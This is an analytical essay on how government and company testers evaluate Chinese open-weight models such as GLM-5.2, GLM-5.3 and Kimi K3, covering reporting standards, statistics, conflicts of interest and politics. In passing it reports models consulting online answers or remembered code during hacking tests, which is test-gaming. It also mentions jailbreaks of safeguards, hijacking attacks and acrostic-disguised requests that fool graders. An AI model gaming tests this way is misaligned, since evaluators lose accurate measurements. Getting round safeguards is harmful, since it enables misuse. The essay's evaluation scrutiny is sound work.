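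Translation can also spoil the harmless questions. The English phrase "kill a child process" sounds violent but is a routine programming term, so it is a good test of whether a model refuses too readily. The Chinese translation may sound purely technical, in which case it doesn't test for this. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote 250 borderline questions for Chinese speakers, some of which refer indirectly to politics, and counted refusals as errors.

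In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax on C-SafeQA, a set of Chinese safety questions. The models gave unsafe answers to 0.9–3.4% of the 538 plain questions and 12–30% of the 8,877 reworded ones. A tester who translated a set of plain English questions might see only the lower rates.

Yang and colleagues tested seven automated graders, and all of them missed more unsafe answers when the request was disguised with an acrostic, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. No grader was best at both catching unsafe answers and avoiding false alarms. An American institute that used its usual grader on Chinese answers could therefore underestimate the risk even if its questions were good.

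Foreign testers can't adopt C-SafeQA's labels without knowing what they mean. Yang and several of his colleagues work for companies in the iFLYTEK group, a Chinese AI developer, and they based the labels on an unpublished internal policy. If that policy follows China's content rules, a frank answer about Tiananmen Square might count as unsafe, even though it would score well on CAISI's political test. Testers could still use the released questions and answers, but they would need to relabel the political ones using a published standard.

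## What evaluation reports disclose

Testers outside iFLYTEK can't fully use C-SafeQA because the policy behind its labels is unpublished. Many other evaluations have similar gaps. Anyone can download the model that CAISI tested, but they also need the details in this table to repeat the test or judge whether it supports CAISI's conclusion.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A developer can sell several versions under one name |
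| Numerical precision | An 8-bit copy can score lower than a 16-bit one |
| Host | Some hosts cut answers short or add filters |
| Settings | Leaving out a recommended prompt can lower a model's scores |
| Agent scaffold | The same model can score higher with different tools |
| Budget | A model that ran out of tokens might have succeeded with more |
| Safeguards on each model | A refusal can look like a lack of skill |
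| Number of runs | The best of three attempts usually beats a single attempt |
| Uncertainty | A small gap may be luck |
| Choice of tests | A tester who picks tests after seeing the results can favour one side |
| Elicitation effort | Extra work on one model's set-up can make its rivals look weak |
| Funding and interests | Readers can look harder at results that benefit the tester |
| Developer's reply | The developer may recognise a fault that the tester missed |

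### The published standards

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces NIST AI 800-3, a report recommending that testers state what their scores estimate. A score may estimate benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions.

Suppose a model takes a 200-question test many times and always gets the same 180 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 90%, with no uncertainty. But another 200 questions might be harder, so its generalized accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 points. Running the same test again would not reduce that error.

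NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. It often gives narrower margins of error but relies on more assumptions, which testers should state.

A second document, the draft NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests from the choice of benchmark to the final report. According to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft advises testers to report uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing transcripts of the model's work and results for individual questions.

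The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they run each task five times. Repeated runs can distinguish between two agents that both succeed 70% of the time when one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't tell in advance which tasks the second will fail.

The guidance that best fits outside testers is *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for third-party evaluators. The Network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators record the host and any known serving details, the settings they tried and rejected, the number of trials, and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends that they keep full logs and compare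 their early results with the developer's scores to catch a faulty set-up.

The guide also advises testers to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report scores only on another, typically 20–30% of the total, a range the Network calls a rule of thumb. That is hard to do with a small benchmark. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score.

Much of what CAISI tested in GLM-5.2 is outside the guide's scope. The guide excludes safeguard tests and agent tests, though many of its practices also apply to agents. It also excludes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task. NIST published a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

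*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the checklist, a report should include an example question, the number of questions, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, a comparison with human performance and the results that would have disproved its conclusions. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the report.

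STREAM is mainly for developers reporting on their own models. One item covers how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which an outside tester can't report. NIST AI 800-2 is for outside testers as well as developers, but CAISI based it partly on its experience working with leading American AI organisations. The statistical advice in NIST AI 800-3 doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation.

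Following much of STREAM would still improve an outside report. CAISI doesn't say how many questions were in its biology test of GLM-5.2, give an example question, or say whether it checked its automated grader against human graders. It could have published the number of questions and an invented example without helping anyone misuse the model.

### Four reports checked against the list

The table compares three government reports with the academic study by Liu and colleagues, who tested how models handle political requests. A dash marks an item missing from the study's description of its models and settings.

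| Item | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name and reasoning level | Name and source of weights | Name only | Most versions, but just "DeepSeek" for one model |
| Precision | Not stated | 8-bit, with reason | Not stated | — |
| Host | CAISI, on rented chips | CAISI, on rented chips | Not described | — |
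| Settings | Developer's, values not given | Developer's, one prompt printed in full | Not stated | Default system prompt, reasoning off |
| Scaffold | Named | Named, with one adaptation | Not stated | None needed |
| Budget | Token limits | Token and message limits | Token limit for the network test only | One answer per request |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Stated for each group of models | Stated | Blocks by the platform's filter count as refusals |
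| Number of runs | Not stated | Five for one hijacking test, otherwise not stated | Ten for the network test only | Apparently one per prompt and language |
| Uncertainty | Overall score only | Each benchmark and overall score | Charts only | — |
| Choice of tests | CAISI says it committed in advance | Public and private tests labelled, no reasons | Reduced set because of hosting | Same requests with different settings |
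| Elicitation | Developer's settings | Developer's settings, effect of one prompt | Not stated | Plain prompts and one attack method |
| Interests | No statement | No statement | No statement | — |
| Developer's reply | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | — |

The GLM-5.2 report is the most complete. In it, CAISI says what it did not do, such as test Z.ai's API or remove the model's refusals. CAISI also quotes Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. In a "CAISI Comment", it agrees that this was probably true but says that Opus 4.6 did significantly better on CAISI's own software test.

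The report's table of results leaves out Opus 4.6's score on that test, so readers have to look it up in CAISI's earlier report on V4 Pro.

The missing number of runs is a bigger problem, although readers can sometimes work it out. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME, which has only 30 problems. A single run with one mistake would give 96.7%, so CAISI must have combined several runs. The smallest number that fits is seven, with 207 right answers out of 210. CAISI's standard error of 0.8 points fits too:

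√(0.986 × 0.014 / 210) ≈ 0.008.

This formula treats seven attempts at one problem as if they were attempts at seven different problems. If the three mistakes were on three different problems, the formula gives about the right error for generalized accuracy, but if all three were on the same problem, the error would be about 1.4 points. Publishing the results for each problem would show how the mistakes were distributed.

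The same issue matters more for ExploitBench, where CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9 points. The standard errors for all four scored models match the simple formula for 1,968 independent results (41 flaws × 16 achievements × three attempts). CAISI may have calculated them another way, but if it used this formula, they probably understate the uncertainty about how well the models would do on other browser flaws. If GLM-5.2's scores on individual flaws had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for performance on similar flaws would be 15/√41, or about 2.3 points.

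The Kimi K3 assessment discloses the least, but UK AISI and CAISI labelled it preliminary. Its text compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. The weights are now public, so other testers can repeat the ExploitBench part, though they would have to guess the original settings.

Liu and colleagues grouped Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B with the open-weight models, although its developer is Chinese. They handle this well by reporting each comparison between countries twice, with Qwen in the open-weight group and then in the Chinese group, so readers can check whether the grouping changed the result. But a reader who wants to repeat the test on "DeepSeek" needs to know which of the company's models was tested.

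### Conflicts of interest, replies and corrections

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. It is obvious that governments fund CAISI and UK AISI, but neither the GLM-5.2 report nor the Kimi K3 assessment explains the terms they agreed with the American developers whose models they tested with safeguards off. Neither discloses whether those companies saw the results before publication.

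STREAM, the Network's guide and ISED's post don't require an outside tester to ask the developer for a reply. STREAM comes closest, because it calls for reports to describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. ISED says developers may need detailed findings to improve their models, but it doesn't mention letting them correct the report.

A reply from the developer could identify mistakes in an evaluation. For example, Z.ai's engineers might have spotted the faulty settings in the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 from a description of the set-up, without seeing any test questions. CAISI quotes the developer's launch claims, but these can't identify mistakes in the test because the developer wrote them beforehand.

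The main drawbacks of showing the developer the findings before publication are delay and the chance that the developer will press for softer wording. CAISI could limit both by giving the developer a week to respond and printing any reply in full next to the findings, while still deciding what the report concludes.

Mistakes can also come to light after publication. CAISI released its V4 Pro report on 1 May 2026 and updated it the next day. UK AISI and CAISI updated their Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August, 20 days after releasing it. Neither report lists the changes, which may have been spelling corrections or new scores. A newspaper that quoted the Kimi K3 assessment in July therefore can't tell whether the figures it quoted are still valid.

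The date on a report can also mislead readers. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July on its cover, but NIST (2026) released its summary on 17 July, so the earlier date is probably when CAISI finished testing. Printing both dates on the report would have made this clear.

The Network recommends version numbers for test code, with separate levels for redesigns, additions and bug fixes. CAISI reported two different July results for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench without such numbers, so readers cannot tell whether it changed the test between them. Reports could use the same system, with a dated line for each change.

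### Public and private test questions

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes. The Princeton researchers found wrong answers in the grading of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark for agents, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. When they used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent predicted its own success more accurately. CAISI's PortBench could have similar faults, but outsiders cannot check because it is private.

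Published test questions can end up in later models' training data, and some models look up answers during a test. CAISI examined its logs from 40 public hacking challenges and found that GPT-5 had used online solutions three times and OpenAI's o3 once. It found no cases among the other nine models.

One compromise is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. ISED suggests using the private ones as a control, since a model that does much better on the public questions may have trained on them. This needs a large test. With 100 public and 100 private questions and a true score of 80% on both, the standard error of the difference is

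√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 points. Training on the public questions would have to add about 11 points before it stood out clearly from chance. ISED also warns that developers can generate new training questions from the published ones, so testers may need to keep most of the test private.

Institutes could also share private tests. Open-weight models make this easier because the second institute can self-host them and keep the questions secret. For example, CAISI could give PortBench to UK AISI, which would download GLM-5.2 and publish its own score. Two separate scores would be a stronger check than the joint Kimi K3 assessment, which gives one set of results. UK AISI could also check the test for unfair tasks and wrong answers. However, every extra copy of the test makes a leak more likely.

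In July 2026 NIST launched a related programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which is voluntary and keeps test data hidden from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute private datasets, and NIST will test leading models on them and share the results. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme will start with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet cover software or hacking. It also wouldn't provide an independent check on PortBench, because CAISI is part of NIST.

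CAISI says it committed to its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results. It could make a claim like this checkable in its next evaluation without sharing any questions. Before testing, it would list its benchmarks, their weights and the scoring rules in a file and publish a cryptographic hash of that file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. CAISI could then publish the file with its results, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the plan hadn't changed.

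## National mandates, rival developers and the framing of findings

A plan fixed before testing would show that CAISI didn't choose its benchmarks to suit the results, but the decision to evaluate Chinese models came from the White House. In July 2025, it instructed CAISI in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate", which left officials free to withhold them.

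### Who asks for the tests

CAISI's duties go beyond political content. In September 2025, NIST listed four subjects that CAISI had to assess: the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and the security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that might come with adversaries' systems.

The institute has had three names. When it was the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart tested American models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI and serve as the AI industry's main contact in government, according to NIST (2025). The newest name, CAISSI, refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties in the same four subjects as before,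 so the latest renaming has changed little about whom the institute tests.

CAISI also has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards. It therefore evaluates Chinese models while also promoting the interests of their American competitors. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, partly because the department's main task is economic growth, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

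UK AISI is part of Britain's science and technology department. When the government renamed it from "Safety" to "Security" Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That excludes most of what CAISI's political tests cover. Transformer reports that CAISI has about $15 million in funding this year, and that UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. Neither institute can order a company to change a model. But the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI.

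UK AISI's choice of models used to be one-sided in the opposite direction. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official writes that the institute published only on American systems until 2026 and that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment. The official complains that the international AI policy community gave China "a free pass".

Japan's institute compared GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 as products, without ranking countries, and addressed its advice to companies deciding which flaws to fix first. Intelligence services also test models, and Just Security reports that Estonia's intelligence service found that DeepSeek R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

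### Who decides what CAISI publishes

Political leaders can affect the public record by delaying the release of test results. According to Just Security, the American institute tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek that September.

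The White House's control over CAISI became more visible in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release. It already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the two companies had renegotiated to reflect the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CNN reported that CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request, because it would conflict with an executive order President Trump planned to sign.

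The order Trump signed on 2 June directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. A week later, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

In the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to keep allowing CAISI to publish its findings where possible. He valued the public findings because they help American businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

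CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, and then assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. So the pause either ended within about five weeks or never applied to Chinese models. Every model named in the titles of CAISI's assessments since September 2025 is Chinese, according to NIST's list of CAISI news.

CAISI's published evaluations no longer cover political content. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, as the Action Plan requires. The June pause can't have started the omission, because CAISI had already left politics out of its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation on 1 May. CAISI may have stopped running the tests, or it may still run them without publishing the results.

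### From findings to headlines

Lutnick introduced the September 2025 DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's wording was more careful. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted CAISI's statement that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and its warning that the measurements had known limitations.

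Lutnick's claim fairly summarized the software and hacking results, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but not the general knowledge results, where the gap was about one point. His conclusion about foreign AI as a whole had even less support, since CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company.

NIST also wrote in its summary that DeepSeek lagged in adoption and that downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. These claims can both be true, but the increase is less alarming than it sounds because DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, that same month.

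Others introduced errors when they retold the findings. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek models cost 35% more than a comparable American model, but CAISI had found that the American model cost 35% less. If a job costs $100 with DeepSeek's model, it costs $65 with the American one, so DeepSeek's costs 54% more. MeriTalk also applied the 20% gap to tasks in general, which made DeepSeek look worse than CAISI had found.

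CAISI described GLM-5.2 more cautiously in 2026 than it had described DeepSeek's models in 2025. It called its 2025 web summary an evaluation that "Finds Shortcomings and Risks" and described DeepSeek's models as "far more susceptible" to attack than American ones. It called the 2026 report simply an "Assessment", and wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, that its safeguards and security were "mixed", and that it appeared "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST kept this cautious language in its web summary.

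The change partly reflects better results, since no public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. But CAISI also became more willing to publish findings unfavorable to American companies. In its table of results, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond and on two of the three mathematics tests. CAISI nevertheless wrote that GLM-5.2 lagged behind "the U.S. frontier", and its main chart still has one trend line for each country.

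Some news coverage was less cautious than CAISI. In June 2026 Axios wrote that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost. But on CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and 36 behind GPT-5.5. In an August headline, Axios called GLM-5.3 "nearly as good at hacking" as American AI. The claim relied on Z.ai's own scores. It fits GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym much better than its result on ExploitBench, where it was more than 20 points behind.

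The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how the same accurate results can support very different accounts of a model. UK AISI and CAISI used the phrase "significantly below" three times in their opening summary but left out the model's one complete attack on a simulated company network. They reported that attack further down, where they concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had given it access. That finding matters more to a small firm's IT manager than the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American model.

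Readers cited whichever parts of the assessment they needed. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire credited it with finding that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI gave no figure in months in their text, although a reader could estimate one from their trend chart.

| Who cited the assessment | What they took from it | What they used it for |
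|---|---|---|
| Shen | Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and leading American models 76.2% | To challenge Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models |
| TechInformed | Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack | To report what a downloadable model can do |
| CFR | Kimi K3 is about six months behind | To question Moonshot's claim to match the best American models |
| Khanna | Safeguards did not stop the attacks | To press for a permanent CAISI director and more testing |
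| Just Security | Two governments published results within days | To argue for regular joint tests and eventual restrictions |

### Comparing countries or comparing ways of release

CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, while UK AISI's July 2026 study compared open-weight models with closed ones. Both comparisons involve nearly the same models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

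UK AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, while CAISI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, so their results could diverge. If an American company published the weights of a model as good as the best closed one, the lag UK AISI measures would drop to zero and the one CAISI measures would stay the same. If a Chinese company instead matched the best American model and kept its weights private, CAISI would find no lag and UK AISI's result would not change.

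The choice of comparison also affects what readers think they should do. A gap between countries suggests policies for competing with other countries, such as limits on chip exports. Defenders can use the gap between closed and open-weight models to judge how long they have to prepare, whatever the developer's nationality. A government that read only CAISI's charts might overlook the risk from American open-weight models.

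The joint Kimi K3 assessment compares models by country in its trend chart, which has an American line and a Chinese point of comparison. It also compares Kimi K3 with closed models, noting that four public ones had already completed the simulated attack.

### The interests of private testers

Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a company evaluating a rival. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both a low score, which would help it sell Claude, and a high score combined with weak safeguards, which would support its argument that developers should restrict access to their best hacking models. Fasano and colleagues make that argument, writing that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model.

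Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, but this doesn't prove that Anthropic is neutral. CAISI's ExploitBench scores are better evidence, because they are also close for the two models. Nobody has yet replicated Anthropic's finding that simple techniques usually bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. This finding most needs an outside check because it most closely fits Anthropic's case for restricted access.

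Security firms have a simpler interest, because alarming results help sell protection. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 produced vulnerable code 43% more often when the prompt described a customer in Tibet, and rounded this up to "almost 50%". Just Security then reported a rise of "as much as half" for politically sensitive topics in general. Each change is small, but a reader of Just Security would not guess that the original gap was 8 percentage points or that it came from the description of one customer.

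Irregular's work shows less sign of exaggeration. It published several findings that make the Chinese models look less dangerous. Kimi K3 found no confirmed new flaws in real software, and GLM-5.3 relied partly on remembered code in most of its successes at finding planted flaws. Pogorelec's headline that GLM-5.3 "cheated its way to correct answers" draws attention to a fault that Irregular had also seen in closed models.

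The Chinese developers have at least as much at stake as their testers. CAISI notes that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. The July figure is more than 600 times the company's 2025 revenue of $105 million. Investors are therefore paying for expected growth, and a disappointing benchmark result could cost them a lot. Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong when it released Kimi K3.

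A biased measurement would normally show up as a score that favours the tester and that others can't reproduce. Leaving aside the safeguard results, which no one has repeated, no such score has appeared for GLM-5.3. Selective publication is much harder to detect. If Anthropic had found GLM-5.3's safeguards strong, it might have published nothing. A public list of the tests each company begins, including abandoned ones, would reveal unpublished results. Medical researchers register trials in advance for the same reason.

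### Chinese tests and Chinese responses

Chinese organisations test American models too. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Its researchers tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and self-replication. They sorted the results into three zones: green for routine use, yellow for use with stronger protection, and red for stopping development or deployment.

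No model reached the red zone in any area. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. All stayed in the green zone for hacking, but those results are now badly out of date because they predate Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, launched a monitoring platform in November 2025. The platform's first report covered 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe. Concordia tested the models on hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of human control, and rated their risk based on their capability and the strength of their safeguards. Capable models with weak safeguards get the worst ratings.

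Chinese testers can download Z.ai's weights, but without agreements like CAISI's, they can test American closed models only with the filters on. This could make the American models look safer and less capable than they are with the filters off. A fair comparison with CAISI's results would have to account for this effect.

Concordia has its own conflict of interest. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, a Concordia researcher called it the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The researcher took it as a sign of more sophisticated risk management in China. Three months later, Concordia and Z.ai jointly published a risk framework. Concordia may well be right about the delay, but its ratings of Z.ai's models warrant the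 same caution as Anthropic's.

Z.ai used its launch to criticise the American approach to access. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company argued for giving advanced defensive tools to developers of open-source software and small security teams, rather than letting a few closed-model companies control the tools. Z.ai also said that GLM-5.3 had refusal training, monitoring and a filter for risky requests. The monitoring and the filter don't come with the weights, so they don't address the criticism that Fasano and colleagues later made of the public model.

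Chinese state media also choose which test results to report. Three days before the British and American results, China Daily reported in *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The score was real and Artificial Analysis is an independent company, but its index puts Chinese models much closer to the frontier than Epoch AI's does. In the same article, an expert suggested that Moonshot's listing would lead global investors to reassess Chinese AI companies.

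### What governments and companies do with the findings

The most direct use of these evaluations is in government buying decisions. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI models for USAi, a platform for federal agencies. The Action Plan also calls for the government to buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". CAISI's political scores could serve as evidence under that rule, but CAISI has published none for a model released in 2026.

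Private companies have no duty to act on the findings. Cursor and Windsurf, two widely used coding tools, have integrated Z.ai's models, according to Just Security. Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek R1 before offering it to customers, but it now warns in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the checking to the customer. A bank may therefore be wrong to assume that its cloud provider has acted on CAISI's reports.

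An article in Just Security argues that NIST should turn the tests into standards for trustworthy models. NIST can't make its guidance binding, but buyers can require suppliers to follow it. NIST's guide to protecting sensitive government information, for example, began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. The article also suggests using test results to decide which Chinese models American companies may host, and for which purposes.

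Such standards would be fairer than a blanket ban if they applied to every model, as the author proposes. But one proposed criterion is alignment with a foreign adversary, which American models would rarely fail. The author also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing, although no one has written the standards yet. American open-weight models might also fail the standards on jailbreaks and hijacking.

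The article also overstates the evidence on politics. It says CAISI found that each new Chinese model aligns more closely with the Communist Party, in English and other languages as well as Mandarin. But in December 2025, CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking about the same score in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model, and it warned against comparing its report that month with the previous one.

The US government doesn't need test results to impose a ban. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could force the company to help Russia's intelligence services. The department could ban models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, on similar grounds. Test results would matter more for a rule that allowed some uses and forbade others, like the department's 2025 rule on connected cars from China and Russia. They would also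 make a ban easier to defend in court and to explain to allies. A ban could not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

Good tests may have little influence even when available. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

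People with opposite aims in the argument over open weights have used the same models as evidence. David Sacks, a co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, presented Kimi K3's success as a reason for less regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He argued that America would lose the AI race if it "bogged" itself down with rules such as government approval of new models. He was writing the day after the launch, when the evidence consisted mainly of Moonshot's claims and early user ratings. In one blind test, developers had preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for designing web pages and apps, but such preferences are little evidence of whether a model is safe to publish.

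*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the model in August by warning about open-weight models with leading hacking skills. The newsletter's view was that GLM-5.3 gave both sides credibility, because Z.ai had shown that an open developer could take precautions but would still publish the weights in the end. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, had already questioned the motive for such warnings. He told Axios in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American companies would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they feared the competition. A commercial motive doesn't settle whether the warning is right, because GLM-5.3's worrying exploit scores come from several testers, including Z.ai itself.

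### Checkable methods and the choice of subject

The main argument for trusting national testers is that the models' weights are public, so others can check the results. A student with rented chips, a Japanese institute or Z.ai itself can run GLM-5.3 on the public ExploitBench tasks and check CAISI's score. A government that invented results would risk exposure within weeks. CAISI has also published findings that don't fit easily with its political mandate, such as that GLM-5.2 was resistant to hijacking and that two American models used online answers during hacking tests.

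This argument is weakest for the tests that nobody else can run, including PortBench and the private biology questions. It also applies only to the accuracy of each result. Suppose three of ten American models and three of ten Chinese models have a serious flaw. A tester who publishes only on the Chinese models will report three flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones. Every report will be correct, but readers will get the false impression that Chinese models are flawed more often.

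CAISI reduces this problem by including American models for comparison, but it decides which ones. MeriTalk pointed out that the DeepSeek report left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have narrowed the gap in safeguards. CAISI also designs some tests around worries about China, including one that scores models for repeating Communist Party claims.

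Part of the imbalance has an innocent explanation. CAISI can test published weights without permission, but its access to closed American models depends on voluntary agreements, and a company that dislikes the results could stop cooperating. Voluntary access doesn't rule out publication, however. In 2024, under its old name, the institute and UK AISI jointly published pre-release tests of American models.

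According to an article in Just Security, regular joint assessments with allies would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the findings as protectionism. Joint assessments would reduce suspicion that one government had skewed the results, but they would do less to reduce suspicion about the choice of models if the allies tested only Chinese ones. Import AI (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a separate American standards body modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator. Such a body could give the Commerce Secretary less influence over what is tested, but it might give companies such as Google more.
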